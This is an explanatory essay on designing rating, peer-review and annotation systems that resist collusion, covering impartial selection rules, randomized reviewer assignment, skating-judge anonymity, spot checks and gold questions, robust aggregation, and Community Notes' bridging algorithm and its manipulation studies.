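Fischer and Klimm's permutation mechanism, from *Optimal Impartial Selection* (2013), wastes fewer votes:

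1. The organiser puts everyone in a random order, and the first person becomes the provisional winner.
2. The next person challenges the provisional winner. Each of them scores one point per nomination from people who come before them in the order, except that the provisional winner's own vote doesn't count for the challenger.
3. A challenger who scores at least as high takes over as provisional winner.
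4. Whoever holds the position at the end of the order wins.

Here too, a vote counts only once the voter can no longer win. On average, half of the favourite's nominators come before the favourite in the order, and the rule guarantees a winner with at least half as many nominations as the favourite.

Alon and colleagues had already shown that no impartial rule can guarantee more than half. Suppose a and b nominate each other and nobody else is nominated. At least one of them, say a, wins at most half the time. If a then withdraws the nomination of b, a's chance of winning cannot change under an impartial rule, even though a is now the only person with a nomination.

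That worst case has almost no votes in it, and the guarantee improves when there are more. *A Near-Optimal Mechanism for Impartial Selection* (2014) shows that the permutation mechanism's guarantee approaches three quarters when the favourite has many nominations. According to *Improved Bounds for Single-Nomination Impartial Selection* (2023), the guarantee is two thirds if everyone must nominate exactly one person.

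### What impartial rules cannot promise

Even so, an impartial rule sometimes picks a winner who is hard to defend. Ron Holzman and Hervé Moulin studied votes in which each participant nominates one other person for a single prize. They proved in 2013 that no impartial rule can guarantee both that a person nominated by everyone else wins and that a person nominated by nobody loses.

With three people, no impartial rule can meet the first requirement. Suppose a nominates b, b nominates c, and c nominates a. Someone has to win, say a. If a switches from b to c, then a and b have both nominated c, so c must win. So a loses the prize by changing their own vote, which means the rule isn't impartial. The same argument works if b or c wins the first vote.

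Alon and colleagues proved something similar for votes in which people may nominate as many others as they like, or nobody. If the organiser awards a fixed number of prizes without using chance, an impartial rule will sometimes give all of them to people with no nominations. This can happen even when everyone but one person gets a prize, because the one left out may be the only one with any nominations. Organisers can avoid some of these results by letting the number of prizes vary, for example by adding one for a runner-up who could otherwise have won by lying.

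A more practical weakness is that impartiality gives nobody a positive reason to be honest. Participants who care only about winning gain nothing by choosing a careful report over a random one. Careful reports take effort, so an organiser would probably still need payments or checks to get them.

### Deals between two people

Under an impartial rule, a participant's own vote can't help them, but a friend's vote still can. Two people who would otherwise have nominated someone else can agree to nominate each other, and both improve their chances. Impartiality may make such deals easier. In the ordinary vote above, c hurts its own chances by nominating b, because b is a rival. Under an impartial rule, the nomination doesn't affect c's chances, so c can offer it as a favour.

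Alon and colleagues prove that a rule immune to these deals can guarantee little more than a random draw. Ignoring the votes and drawing one winner at random from n people guarantees 1/n of the best nomination count. If no group can make all its members better off by misreporting, a rule can guarantee at most 1/(n − 1). With 100 participants, the random draw guarantees 1/100 and the immune rule at most 1/99.

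The proof needs only two colluders. If nobody nominates anyone, at least two people, a and b, each win with probability at most 1/(n − 1). Suppose they then nominate each other. If the rule is immune to deals, at least one of them, say a, is no better off. Now a withdraws the nomination a gave b, which can't change a's own chance. a is then the only person nominated, and still wins with probability at most 1/(n − 1).

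The theory also assumes that people care only about winning the prize themselves. Olckers and Walsh report that nepotism is common in practice. In one study they cover, entrepreneurs competing for loans slanted their reports in favour of friends and family. An impartial rule does not prevent this, or bias from a rater with an outside stake in who wins.

### Banning returned ratings

An organiser who can't remove the incentive to trade favours can still make such trades harder to carry out. The simplest assignment rule bans mutual review, so if a rates b's work, b may not rate a's. This prevents a direct exchange but not a rating ring, so the organiser can also ban cycles of three or more people.

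If every participant both rates and receives ratings, the organiser cannot ban every cycle. We can trace a path from any rater to someone whose work they rate, then to someone whose work that person rates, and so on. Because the pool is finite, the path must eventually return to someone already on it. To avoid cycles completely, the organiser needs raters who have no work of their own in the pool.

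Short cycles are much easier to prevent. The organiser can, for example, split the pool into five groups arranged in a circle and have each group rate only the next one. A rater's favour can then be returned only through a chain that includes every group, so a colluding ring needs at least five members, and each must be assigned the next member's work. But only a fifth of the pool can rate any given piece of work, and the people who understand it best may be in the wrong group.

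Such a ban also covers only one round of ratings. Researchers submit papers to several conferences a year, and a reviewer can return a favour at the next one. Annotators who work together for months can do the same. To prevent this, the organiser would have to track earlier rounds as well, and still couldn't track favours that people return outside the pool.

### Capping the chance of any match

*Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments* (Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) addresses a different weakness, which is that reviewers can influence which papers they are assigned. Large conferences let reviewers bid for papers. A program combines the bids with other information, such as the reviewers' own publications, into a similarity score for each pair of reviewer and paper, then picks the assignment with the highest total score. Someone who knows how the program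 works can bid strategically to get a friend's paper and praise it, or to get a rival's paper and rate it poorly.

Jecmen and colleagues limit the chance that any such attempt succeeds. Let S(r, p) be the similarity between reviewer r and paper p, F(r, p) the probability that r gets p, and Q(r, p) a cap that the organisers choose. The program then has to

maximise the sum over all pairs of S(r, p) × F(r, p)

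subject to three conditions:

- F(r, p) lies between 0 and Q(r, p) for every pair;
- each reviewer's probabilities add up to no more than the number of papers they can take;
- each paper's probabilities add up to the number of reviewers it needs.

A computer can solve this kind of problem quickly. A second step draws an assignment by lottery, so that each pair occurs with exactly the probability the first step gave it.

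A cap lowers match quality because it sometimes forces the program to use a second-best reviewer. Suppose there are two reviewers and two papers, and each reviewer has a similarity of 10 with a different paper and 6 with the other. The best assignment scores 20. With a cap of 50%, the program has to choose at random, with equal odds, between that assignment and the reverse, which scores 12, so the average falls to 16, or 80% of the best.

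The loss is smaller at a large conference, where most papers have several suitable reviewers. Jecmen and colleagues used similarity scores reconstructed from ICLR 2018, with 2,435 reviewers and 911 papers. They assumed three reviewers per paper and at most six papers per reviewer. With a cap of 50% on every pair, the assignment kept 90.8% of the best possible total similarity. It is unclear how much worse the reviews would be, because the scores only measured how closely a paper's text resembled the reviewer's earlier work.

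They also simulated a reviewer who bids for one target paper and against all the others. Under the standard method, the reviewer with the eighth-highest similarity to a paper never got it without bidding and always got it with a manipulative bid. Even the hundredth-best match succeeded more than a quarter of the time. The cap held every reviewer's success rate to 50% or less. It slightly helped manipulators from unrelated fields, because it widened the set of possible reviewers. Their chances were low anyway, though, and their bids would look odd to the organisers.

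The cap works whatever the reviewer's motive, so it also limits people with a grudge or an outside stake, which an impartial rule does not. But a reviewer who loses nothing by bidding dishonestly may still try for a 50% chance of being assigned the paper. Organisers can lower the cap if they accept worse matches between reviewers and papers, but only while each paper can still get enough reviewers. One small conference in the data had 24 reviewers and needed three per paper, and a cap of 10% would give each paper at most 2.4 on average.

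A trade of favours is harder to complete than a single favour, since both reviewers have to get the right paper. If the two draws were independent, a 50% cap on each reviewer's chance of getting the right paper would let both return the favour at most a quarter of the time. The lottery doesn't guarantee independence, but its randomness also makes it harder for colluders to check on each other. Jecmen and colleagues leave open what to do about reviewers who get each other's papers anyway and then agree to trade good scores.

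Organisers can also keep associates off the same paper. Jecmen and colleagues divided the ICLR reviewers into random groups of 15, to stand in for people at the same institution. Separating the members of each group caused no further loss of similarity. With just three groups of 811, the assignment still kept 99.1% of the similarity possible under the cap alone. In general, there is probably no efficient way to enforce limits on arbitrary pairs of reviewers.

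This kind of separation also helps with shared error, since people from one institution may have similar opinions even if they have made no deal. An organiser who uses AI judges could apply the same rule to models from one developer. Random assignment should have few drawbacks for everyday annotation, where most workers can judge most items. It would have more for specialised tasks that only a few people can assess.

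### Anonymity

Organisers can also hide who gave which rating. The usual argument is that this protects honest raters from retaliation. An annotator who finds serious faults in a colleague's work may worry about how that colleague will rate theirs next week. Some platforms deal with this by revealing both ratings at the same time. Anonymity can also undermine deals, because a rater can accept a favour and then secretly rate honestly, much as a secret ballot makes it risky to buy votes. But anonymity also makes cheats harder to catch.

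After vote-trading scandals at the 1998 and 2002 Winter Olympics, the International Skating Union stopped publishing which judge gave which score. In *How ski jumping gets Olympic judging right* (2014), the economist Eric Zitzewitz describes two of his own studies of judging. The first compared athletes' scores with and without a judge from their own country on the panel.

Judges in both ski jumping and figure skating favoured their compatriots. In ski jumping, the other four judges marked those athletes down slightly, which cancelled the advantage. In figure skating, the other judges marked them up as well, and this accounted for most of the benefit of having a compatriot on the panel. Skaters also gained from compatriots who were judging other events, which suggests that judges traded votes across events. A ban on returning favours within a single event would not have prevented those trades.

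After the union made scores anonymous, outsiders could no longer see how each judge had voted, but they could still compare skaters' results with and without a compatriot on the panel. In the second study, Zitzewitz found that the bias grew by about 20% after the change, and concludes that openness worked better in this case.

That is evidence against anonymity, but the union also enlarged the panels, made the scoring more objective and added a random element at the same time. According to Sportcal, a computer picked nine of up to 12 judges, and the union then dropped the highest and lowest marks. On a full panel of 12, a sold vote therefore had at least a one-in-four chance of not counting. Zitzewitz objects that this mostly added noise, and in one case the draw changed who won a medal. Most of these changes should have reduced bias or left it unchanged, so anonymity plausibly caused the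 increase, but a before-and-after comparison can't isolate its effect. The union planned a better comparison, in which junior events would keep judges' names next to their scores.

According to the skating writer Bev Smith, members of the union voted 30 to 24 in June 2014 to end anonymous judging, short of the two-thirds majority required. Supporters had presented anonymity as a way to stop national federations from pressuring judges. But those federations also chose the judges, and Zitzewitz found that they tended to send the most biased ones to the Olympics, whereas ski jumping's international federation chose the judges itself and picked the least biased. A leaderboard that let AI developers choose the judges would have the same problem as figure skating, whether or not it published the judges' names.

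The skating result probably depends on whom the union hid the scores from. An annotation company can hide reviewers' names from the people they review and still keep a complete record for its own checks. That protects honest raters without protecting cheats, if the company wants to find them. Outsiders have to trust that it does, and the skating union gave them little reason for such trust when it removed judges' identities from old score sheets. Random assignment partly solves this problem. If a conference caps the probability of each reviewer-paper match at 50%, it can publish its similarity scores and assignment program, and authors still can't work out from them who reviewed their papers.

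## Third view: check a sample of ratings against trusted answers

Random assignment and anonymity make favours harder to return, but they give raters no reason to read carefully. The third view is that the organiser should compare some of each rater's ratings with a trusted judgement. In a spot check, the organiser has an expert judge an item that raters have already judged. A gold question is one whose answer the organiser already knows, placed unmarked among ordinary tasks.

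The main advantage of these checks is that other raters can't affect the result. Even if all the other raters have agreed to lie, a rater who expects an expert to judge the item can still do best by being honest. Checks also catch errors that raters share, unless the expert makes them too.

*Mechanical TA 2* (2021) describes such checks in a peer-grading system for university courses. The system picks assignments at random by default, but an instructor can target those with high grades. A teaching assistant grades each chosen assignment with the same rubric as the students, then marks each student's review of it out of ten. An organiser could also target raters flagged by a ring detector, a program that searches for groups trading good scores.

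### When a check deters cheating

Suppose a rater can save effort worth E by not reading an item, and a false rating also brings a gain of G, such as a favour from a friend. The organiser checks each report with probability p, and a rater who fails a check loses L. A cheat gains G + E but expects to lose p × L, so cheating doesn't pay if

p × L > G + E

If reading an answer takes a dollar's worth of effort and the favour is worth another dollar, the penalty has to exceed $20 when the organiser checks one report in ten, and $200 when the organiser checks one in a hundred.

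This assumes that cheats always fail a check and honest raters never do. Suppose instead that careful raters disagree with the expert 20% of the time, and raters who don't read disagree 50% of the time. Cheating then adds only 30 percentage points to the chance of failing a check, so if one report in ten is checked, the penalty has to exceed $2/(0.1 × 0.3), or about $67. Honest raters would lose an average of $1.33 per report in undeserved penalties, and the organiser would probably have to raise their pay to keep them.

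In theory, even rare checks work if the penalty is harsh enough. But *Spot Check Equivalence* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that most organisers can't pay people less than zero. The most an annotator can usually lose is some pay and future work, and future work matters little to someone who is about to leave. Public voters on a leaderboard have even less to lose. At the same check rate, it would take a penalty of more than $500 to deter a bettor who would gain $50 from a false vote.

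When a trusted judge makes mistakes, raters can also earn more by being dishonest. Suppose 90% of submissions are good, and students and teaching assistants each judge correctly 80% of the time. A student who finds a submission bad should still expect the assistant to call it good 62% of the time, because good submissions are common. If every match with the assistant earns the same reward, the student can expect to earn more by saying "good", and checking more often doesn't help.

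Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown (2019), in *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems*, solve this by making the chance of a check depend on the grade the student reports. Students earn a reward only if an assistant checks them and agrees. A student who reports "bad" is less likely to match the assistant but more likely to be checked. If the reward is worth 25 times the effort of grading, the paper's conditions hold in this example when the assistant checks about 91% of "bad" reports and 32% of "good" ones. The researchers also prove that varying the rate this way takes less of the assistants' time than a fixed rate.

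### Adding peer prediction can mean more checks

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, argue that an organiser who can check only a few items may make things worse by using peer prediction on the rest to compensate. They compare two schemes that pay raters for agreeing with a trusted grade on checked items. On unchecked items, one scheme pays a flat amount and the other uses peer prediction.

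Their argument relies on a cheap signal, such as an essay's length, that every rater can see without effort. In the earlier example of Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, honest raters with 80% accuracy scored 0.18 per item, and raters who shared a code unrelated to quality scored 0.50. Suppose the organiser applies the same rule to checked items, using an expert who is always right. There, an honest rater scores 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 and a rater who follows the code scores 0. If careful reading costs 0.03, the two schemes compare as follows:

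- With flat pay on unchecked items, honesty pays if 0.30p > 0.03. Checking just over 10% of reports is enough, whatever other raters do.
- With peer prediction on unchecked items, each rater gets 0.30p + 0.18(1 − p) − 0.03 if everyone is honest and 0.50(1 − p) if everyone follows the code. Honesty pays better only if the organiser checks more than about 56%.

Flat pay is the same whatever a rater reports, so the checks only have to outweigh the effort of reading. Peer prediction adds a reward for agreeing on an easy signal, which the checks must also outweigh. Gao and colleagues prove that combining peer prediction with checks never needs fewer checks than flat pay does if, ignoring effort, peer prediction alone would pay raters more for reporting the easy signal than for reporting honestly. Under fairly natural conditions, this result covers every peer-prediction scheme they know of that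 works without advance knowledge of how raters' opinions relate.

A classroom example in *Incentives for Truthful Peer Grading* (de Alfaro, Shavlovsky and Polychronopoulos, 2015) leads to the same conclusion. Their peer-grading tool, CrowdGrader, compares a student's grades with the instructor's where it can and with other students' where it can't. Suppose a review takes five minutes and all the reviewers give a submission the same grade, one point out of ten away from the correct one. With the paper's figures for the value of students' time and marks, a student gains by reading the submission and moving towards the correct grade only if the chance of being compared with the instructor is above 50%. In a class of 100 where everyone reviews five submissions, the instructor has to grade 13 submissions to reach that chance. If students whom the instructor didn't check got a flat mark instead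 of being compared with one another, the threshold would fall to 25% and the instructor would have to grade six. De Alfaro and colleagues keep the comparison between students partly because it would be unfair to penalise only those whom the instructor happened to check.

The result of Gao and colleagues depends on what the organiser is worried about. In the numerical example, honesty is an equilibrium under peer prediction even without checks, because a rater whose colleagues are honest earns 0.15 by reading and 0 by following the code. The extra checks are needed only to make honesty more attractive than a shortcut that all the raters take together.

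They also hold the rewards fixed and assume that the organiser doesn't mind how much it pays out, which is reasonable for grades or badges but not for wages. Xu and colleagues object that an organiser can reduce the number of checks as far as it likes by raising the rewards. In the example with flat pay, rewards ten times as large would cut the necessary check rate from 10% to 1%. In practice, the choice between schemes then depends on which costs less in total.

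To compare costs, Xu and colleagues simulated 50 raters who judged 500 items, with five raters per item and error rates taken from a real crowdsourcing task. Raters' pay rose with the number of colleagues they outscored. At a moderate level of effort, paying for simple matches motivated raters better than checking 60% of the items against true answers. Correlated Agreement did slightly worse than checking 50%, and Kong's determinant scheme did badly because its scores were very noisy. But the simulated raters made their mistakes independently and always reported what they saw. The simulation therefore left out the most important assumption, that raters can also report a signal that takes little effort to get.

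That assumption seems realistic for AI outputs. Xu and colleagues note that it is much easier to judge whether an answer sounds authoritative than whether it is true. De Alfaro and colleagues consider arbitrary codes implausible in a classroom, because students whose own work got a bad grade under the code would object, but annotators who rate a chatbot's answers have no such reason to object. I therefore expect peer prediction to be a poor supplement to checks when raters can communicate, and a more useful one when they work separately on questions without obvious shortcuts.

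No matter how frequent they are, random checks don't deter raters from copying a chatbot that is right as often as a careful rater, because a copier does just as well on the checked items.

### A supervised grading tree

With ordinary spot checks, the instructor's work grows in proportion to the class. De Alfaro and colleagues avoid this by arranging the students in a tree:

1. The instructor is at the top, the students fill the levels below, and the submissions are at the bottom.
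2. Each student reviews several submissions. The person directly above reviews one of the same submissions, but the student doesn't know which one.
3. The student loses marks according to the square of the difference between the two grades.

All students have the same job of grading submissions. Because the instructor grades honestly, students on the top level do best by grading honestly too. The next level then has honest supervisors, so the same argument applies there and at each level below. If each student reviews K submissions, any one review has a 1/K chance of being checked, so the penalty must exceed K times the effort saved. With five reviews of five minutes each, the penalty must be worth more than 25 minutes of work.

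A tree with five students below each person and five levels of students holds 3,905 students, and the instructor grades only five submissions. The instructor would have to grade about 500 submissions to give every student a 50% chance of being compared directly with the instructor.

The tree is weak because each level relies on the one above. If a student just below the instructor cheats despite the penalty, the five students below gain by matching the false grades, and the problem can spread through a branch of 780 people. De Alfaro and colleagues acknowledge that an honest student with a careless supervisor also loses marks unfairly. They have tested only the version without a tree. In that test, the share of students who gave only top marks fell from 24.3% to 11.3% after instructors began grading some submissions.

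Zarkoob and colleagues describe a similar proposal by Naman Goel and Boi Faltings, in which the organiser uses gold questions to motivate a small group of raters, then compares everyone else with that group on ordinary tasks. Annotation projects where workers already review other workers' output could adopt this fairly easily, but a reviewer and a worker who share a Slack channel could also agree on a shortcut.

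### Correcting ratings with audited papers

Trusted answers can also be used to correct bad ratings. *Incentivizing Effort and Precision in Peer Grading* (Chakraborty, Jindal and Nath, 2018) proposes a mechanism in which the instructor has secretly graded half of the papers each student receives. Comparing the student's grades with the instructor's on these papers shows the student's average error and how much the error varies. If a student marks these papers two points too low on average, the mechanism adds two points to the student's other grades. It then combines the corrected grades, giving more weight to consistent graders. Students can ask for a regrade of their own papers, and graders earn a bonus based on how much their grades improved the final score.

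Marking every rival down by the same amount therefore achieves nothing, and careless grading lowers the grader's expected result. The proof still holds if students care, within limits, about doing better than their classmates, but it assumes that each grader has the same bias on every paper. Someone who grades fairly except for one friend's paper would usually pass the audit, so the mechanism also needs anonymous papers.

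Chakraborty and colleagues tested the new mechanism on 69 first-year students in a computing course. In one session, 27 students were graded by the median of their peers' grades, a common rule in online courses. In the other, 42 were graded by the new mechanism. Each session had three rounds. In each round, students graded one part of a quiz for five anonymous classmates, then saw the grades they had received. Cash prizes depended on rank, which gave students a reason to mark rivals down.

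Average grades were within 2% of the correct ones in the first two rounds. In the third, students marked each other down by similar amounts under both rules, 13% to 17% of the available marks. The paper attributes this to growing competition, although the third round also used a different question. The median rule gave 4 of its 27 students a grade of 1 instead of the correct 2. The new mechanism gave 41 of its 42 students the correct grade and the remaining student half a point too much.

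This is some evidence that audited papers can correct biased grades, but it doesn't show that they discourage students from giving biased grades. The groups were small, and each rule had only one session, so differences between the two groups could explain part of the result. Students asked for 4 regrades under the median rule and 3 under the new one. The paper calls that difference significant, but it could easily be due to chance.

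Other studies of peer grading also support correction. *Scaling Success* (Paul, Mantravadi and colleagues, 2025), a review of 122 such studies, describes LearnEval, a system that first had students grade samples with known scores. Using the results to weight the students' later grades raised the correlation with instructors' grades from 0.19 to 0.72. The review finds no weighting method that is best in every setting.

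### When there is no trusted answer

Instructors can always grade another essay, but Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) note in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* that comparisons of AI outputs often have no correct answer to check against. If an organiser penalised annotators for disagreeing with an expert about which of two condolence letters is kinder, they would have an incentive to guess the expert's taste.

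Some outputs, such as very large programs, are also beyond the expert's skill to judge. An expert who mistakes confidence for accuracy will pass raters who make the same mistake and fail those who don't. Better experts cost more, too. If an expert judgement costs $50 and an ordinary label costs $5, checking one label in ten doubles the bill.

The usual reply is to check only items that have clear answers. This should catch raters who don't read the outputs, because they can't tell which items are clear. It is less effective against raters who do each other favours, since a careful colluder can rate the clear items honestly and lie about the close calls. On a leaderboard where the top models are a few points apart, those lies could change the order.

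### Raters who recognise the test

Gold questions work only if raters can't tell them from ordinary tasks. Organisers often reuse them, so raters who pool information can learn to recognise them, a weakness that Alessandro Checco, Jo Bates and Gianluca Demartini studied in 2018. Those raters can then take care only on the gold questions. One solution is to check work after raters have submitted it and can no longer change their answers. Another is to keep replacing the gold questions, but that is expensive if experts have to prepare each one.

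Liu and colleagues reduce the cost by using a reward model to find new gold questions among the ordinary comparisons. The model selects the pairs for which it predicts people's preference with the most confidence, and experts can then remove any bad choices. On most of the six preference datasets tested, the most confident tenth of the model's predictions matched the existing labels more than 90% of the time.

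They then recruited 90 people on Prolific to make nine comparisons each, two of which were gold questions. Half of the participants got gold questions that looked like all the others. The other half got the same two questions with an added instruction to choose a particular answer, a common way to check attention in surveys. Everyone who got both right earned a bonus. The table shows how accurate participants were on the other seven comparisons:

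| Type of gold question | Passed both | Failed at least one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked like the others | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Contained an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The disguised questions were somewhat better at identifying careful annotators, but the 11-point difference is less than one comparison out of seven. Every group had gold questions, so the experiment can't show how much they increased effort. All the comparisons had fairly clear answers, and the study didn't test whether annotators could defeat the questions by working together.

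Two gold questions are also far fewer than the few tens to a hundred that Liu and colleagues recommend. In their model, annotators who earn a bonus for passing a test reduce their effort until they are only just safe from failing. If effort were fixed, the effect of luck on who passes would shrink exponentially as the organiser added questions. Because annotators adjust their effort, it shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of gold questions. Going from 25 questions to 100 therefore reduces it by a factor of only about 2.4.

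Gold questions chosen because a reward model is certain about them will probably also be easy for a chatbot, so an annotator who copies a chatbot's answers would pass. To catch copying, an organiser needs questions that experts get right and chatbots get wrong, and these become harder to find as the models improve.

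## Fourth view: expect some colluders and aggregate around them

People who hold the fourth view assume that some raters will cheat despite the payments, assignment rules and checks meant to keep them honest, so they combine the ratings in a way that limits the damage. The organiser doesn't need to know who the cheats are or what they want, so this approach also covers raters with an outside stake, whom pay and penalties rarely deter.

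### What a median can absorb

Suppose ten raters score an answer out of ten. Seven are honest and all say 6, and three have agreed to say 10. The mean rises from 6 to 7.2, but the median, the midpoint of the sorted scores, stays at 6. If the scale went up to 1,000, the three could push the mean above 300 and the median would still be 6.

That works so well because the honest raters agree. If their scores are instead 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, the honest mean and median are both 6. Three scores of 10 again raise the mean to 7.2, but they raise the median to 7.5. A minority of colluders can't push the median outside the range of honest scores, but that range is wide when opinions differ. On a yes-or-no question the median is the majority vote, and two colluders can overturn an honest vote of four to three.

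Colluders also need only a majority of the people who rate a particular item. If 30% of a large pool colludes and the organiser assigns raters at random, colluders outnumber honest raters on about 22% of items with three raters each, and on about 5% of items with ten. If raters choose their own items, a much smaller group can form a majority on the ones it cares about. A median also doesn't correct errors that raters share, which is a problem for panels of AI judges too.

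### When most raters are unreliable

An organiser with some trusted ratings can find the good items even when most raters in the pool are colluders. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, prove this for a pool with as many items as raters, where each item has a quality between 0 and 1. A share α of the raters are reliable, meaning that their ratings match the organiser's on average and their errors are independent. The rest can do anything, including coordinate with full knowledge of how the reliable raters behave.

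The organiser wants the best share β of the items. With at least 99% probability, the method picks that many items with an average quality at most ε below the best possible, provided that, up to constant factors:

- each rater judges 1/(βα³ε⁴) randomly assigned items;
- the organiser judges log(1/(αβε))/(βε²) items.

Neither number depends on the size of the pool, because the organiser only has to tell a few large groups apart rather than check each rater. Reliable raters roughly agree about which items are best, so they form a group that contains a share α of the pool. If α is 20%, the pool can contain at most five separate groups of that size, and the organiser can choose the one that best matches a small sample of trusted ratings.

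The difficulty is finding the groups, because in a large pool two raters have almost never judged the same item. The algorithm gets around this by filling in the gaps:

1. It builds a complete table with a row for each rater, in which each row marks the items that the rater would probably put in the top share β.
2. It chooses the marks that best fit the actual ratings, but restricts how much the rows can differ from one another overall. This makes it possible to learn about one rater from others with similar opinions.
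3. It compares every row with the organiser's own ratings, keeps the best-matching share α of the rows, and averages them to select the items.

Each row can mark at most a share β of the items. Otherwise, a spammer who gave top marks to half the items would have more influence than an honest rater who gave them only to the best tenth.

If fewer than half of the raters are reliable, the organiser needs trusted ratings. Suppose 40% of the pool is honest, and another 40% behaves in exactly the same way except that it has secretly shuffled the items, for example rating item 7 as if it were item 12. The two groups are the same size and equally consistent, so no calculation on the ratings alone can show which one is honest.

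However, the method requires many ratings from each rater. If 40% of raters are reliable, half of the items count as good and the organiser accepts a loss of 0.2, the formulas give about 160 ratings for the organiser and nearly 20,000 for each rater, ignoring constant factors. Steinhardt and colleagues say that the organiser's number is close to the minimum but that the raters' number probably isn't. The theorem is therefore more useful as evidence that the problem is solvable than as a guide to how many ratings to buy. It also assumes that reliable raters make mistakes independently, which they won't if many of them ask the same chatbot.

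### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, uses a different kind of robust aggregation. Contributors write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other contributors rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X shows a note publicly if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it helpful. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have introduced similar systems.

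X doesn't ask contributors for their views. It infers them from past ratings, using a model that Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe in *Gaming Consensus*:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the average tendency to rate notes as helpful, i_u is how generous rater u is, and i_n is how helpful note n is in general. f_u and f_n are the viewpoints of the rater and the note, and their product is positive when the two are on the same side. In practice, the viewpoint dimension mostly corresponds to left and right in politics. The algorithm finds the values that best fit all the ratings, with a penalty on large values, and a note appears publicly only if its i_n is above 0.40.

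One camp's support isn't enough for a note to appear. Suppose that left-wing raters have a viewpoint of −0.5 and right-wing raters 0.5, and that μ and i_u add up to 0.3 for everyone. For each note, the fit amounts to drawing a straight line through a plot of ratings against raters' viewpoints and reading off its height at zero. If 90 left-wing raters call a note helpful and 10 right-wing raters call it unhelpful, the line falls from 1 (helpful) to 0 (unhelpful), and its height at zero is 0.5. Subtracting 0.3 leaves a score of about 0.2, so the note stays hidden although 90% of its ratings are positive. It would get the same score if the left-wing camp had 9,000 members. A note that 80% of each camp calls helpful scores about 0.5 and appears.

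If only left-wing raters respond, many different lines fit equally well, and the penalties determine which one the model uses. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the penalties as 0.15 for the general score and 0.03 for the viewpoint. Because the viewpoint has the smaller penalty, the model attributes much of the support to it, and the note in this example would score only about 0.3.

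### Tests against coordinated raters

Some people do try to coordinate ratings. Columbia Journalism Review describes a note that gained helpful status about three hours after a contributor proposed it. The disputed post's author then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and it lost that status after about a day. The magazine's researchers found at least twenty more such appeals by this channel and one other. The appeal may not have caused the change, since notes also lose their status through ordinary disagreement.

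Truong and colleagues tested this kind of suppression by running X's published code on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 raters. When about 12% of the raters consistently marked down every helpful note, the algorithm published no helpful notes. When about 20% marked down only the helpful notes from one side, those notes disappeared and the others were almost unaffected. If honest raters were polarised or mostly rated notes from one side, as few as 5% of raters could suppress nine tenths of the targeted notes.

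The system filters out raters whose ratings match the final outcome less than two thirds of the time. This worked while there were few bad raters, but when they made up more than about 12% of raters, they changed the outcomes and so passed the filter.

Even with only honest raters, the algorithm withheld 30% to 40% of helpful notes in the baseline simulation and more in most of the others. In a smaller simulation where everyone rated every note, it withheld only 1.3%. Much of the loss therefore seems to come from having too few ratings, which also makes a note easier to manipulate.

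Selvam and colleagues studied the opposite problem, promoting a note that doesn't deserve it. The algorithm infers viewpoints from behaviour, so colluders can build rating histories that make them look like opponents and then all support the same note. Using real ratings up to January 2025, the researchers estimated that up to 10.7% of notes with below-median scores could be lifted over the threshold with fewer than ten added ratings each. None of the notes that scored low enough to count as "not helpful" could be lifted that way. The attack would cost about $30 per note, mostly for phone plans, because X requires a verified number for each account.

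The two sets of results are more consistent than they look. The simulated notes had about 92 ratings each on average, so if 12% of raters are bad, a note gets about eleven bad ratings. Both studies suggest that ten or twenty coordinated ratings can decide the status of many notes.

These figures are for simplified versions of the system, and four of Selvam's co-authors work on Community Notes at X. The live system also looks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes, recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, and requires at least four helpful ratings from each side. In response to the study, X added a check that recalculates each score using only ratings from people it had asked to rate, and blocks the note if the two scores differ too much. This check borrows from the second view, since colluders can no longer rely on choosing what they rate. If X sampled 1% of raters,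 an attacker would need about a hundred times as many accounts.

Another option is to give some raters less weight. The model treats every rater as equally informative about quality once it has allowed for their viewpoint. It also starts new raters near the political centre, where their support counts as neutral. In *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) weight each rater by how well their ratings follow the estimated quality of notes after allowing for viewpoint. They fitted the model to 45 million real ratings and then added coordinated attacks on highly rated notes. Weighting reduced the squared change in the targeted notes' scores by 8% to 39%. The scores themselves moved only 4% to 22% less, so most of the damage remained. The method also needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings to reach the same accuracy.

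### Rating notes that AI models write

Community Notes raters now also evaluate AI outputs on a large scale. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed that both people and language models write notes but only people rate them, and X opened the system to AI writers in September 2025. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that by June 2026, a single AI writer produced 52% of the notes that reached helpful status.

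X's own team runs that writer. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, DiResta (2026) reports that X runs all six dominant AI writers. The company therefore both runs the system and is its largest participant. Miller and colleagues say that their writer uses the same public interface and follows the same rules as its competitors. Those rules let a writer submit more notes if raters liked its earlier ones. Allowing only humans to rate notes prevents a developer from having its models approve each other's notes, but it doesn't stop the developer from recruiting people to approve them.

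For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran an independent AI writer for three months and compared the 1,614 notes it published with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Centrists rated the AI notes about ten percentage points more favourably, and right-leaning raters also favoured them, by a smaller margin. Yet only 13% of the AI notes reached helpful status, against 18% of the human notes. AI writers had to wait until enough users had flagged a post, so their notes usually arrived later and collected a median of 22 ratings instead of 51. The penalty on large values pulls down the scores of notes with few ratings. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher than the human notes, at 0.21 against 0.18.

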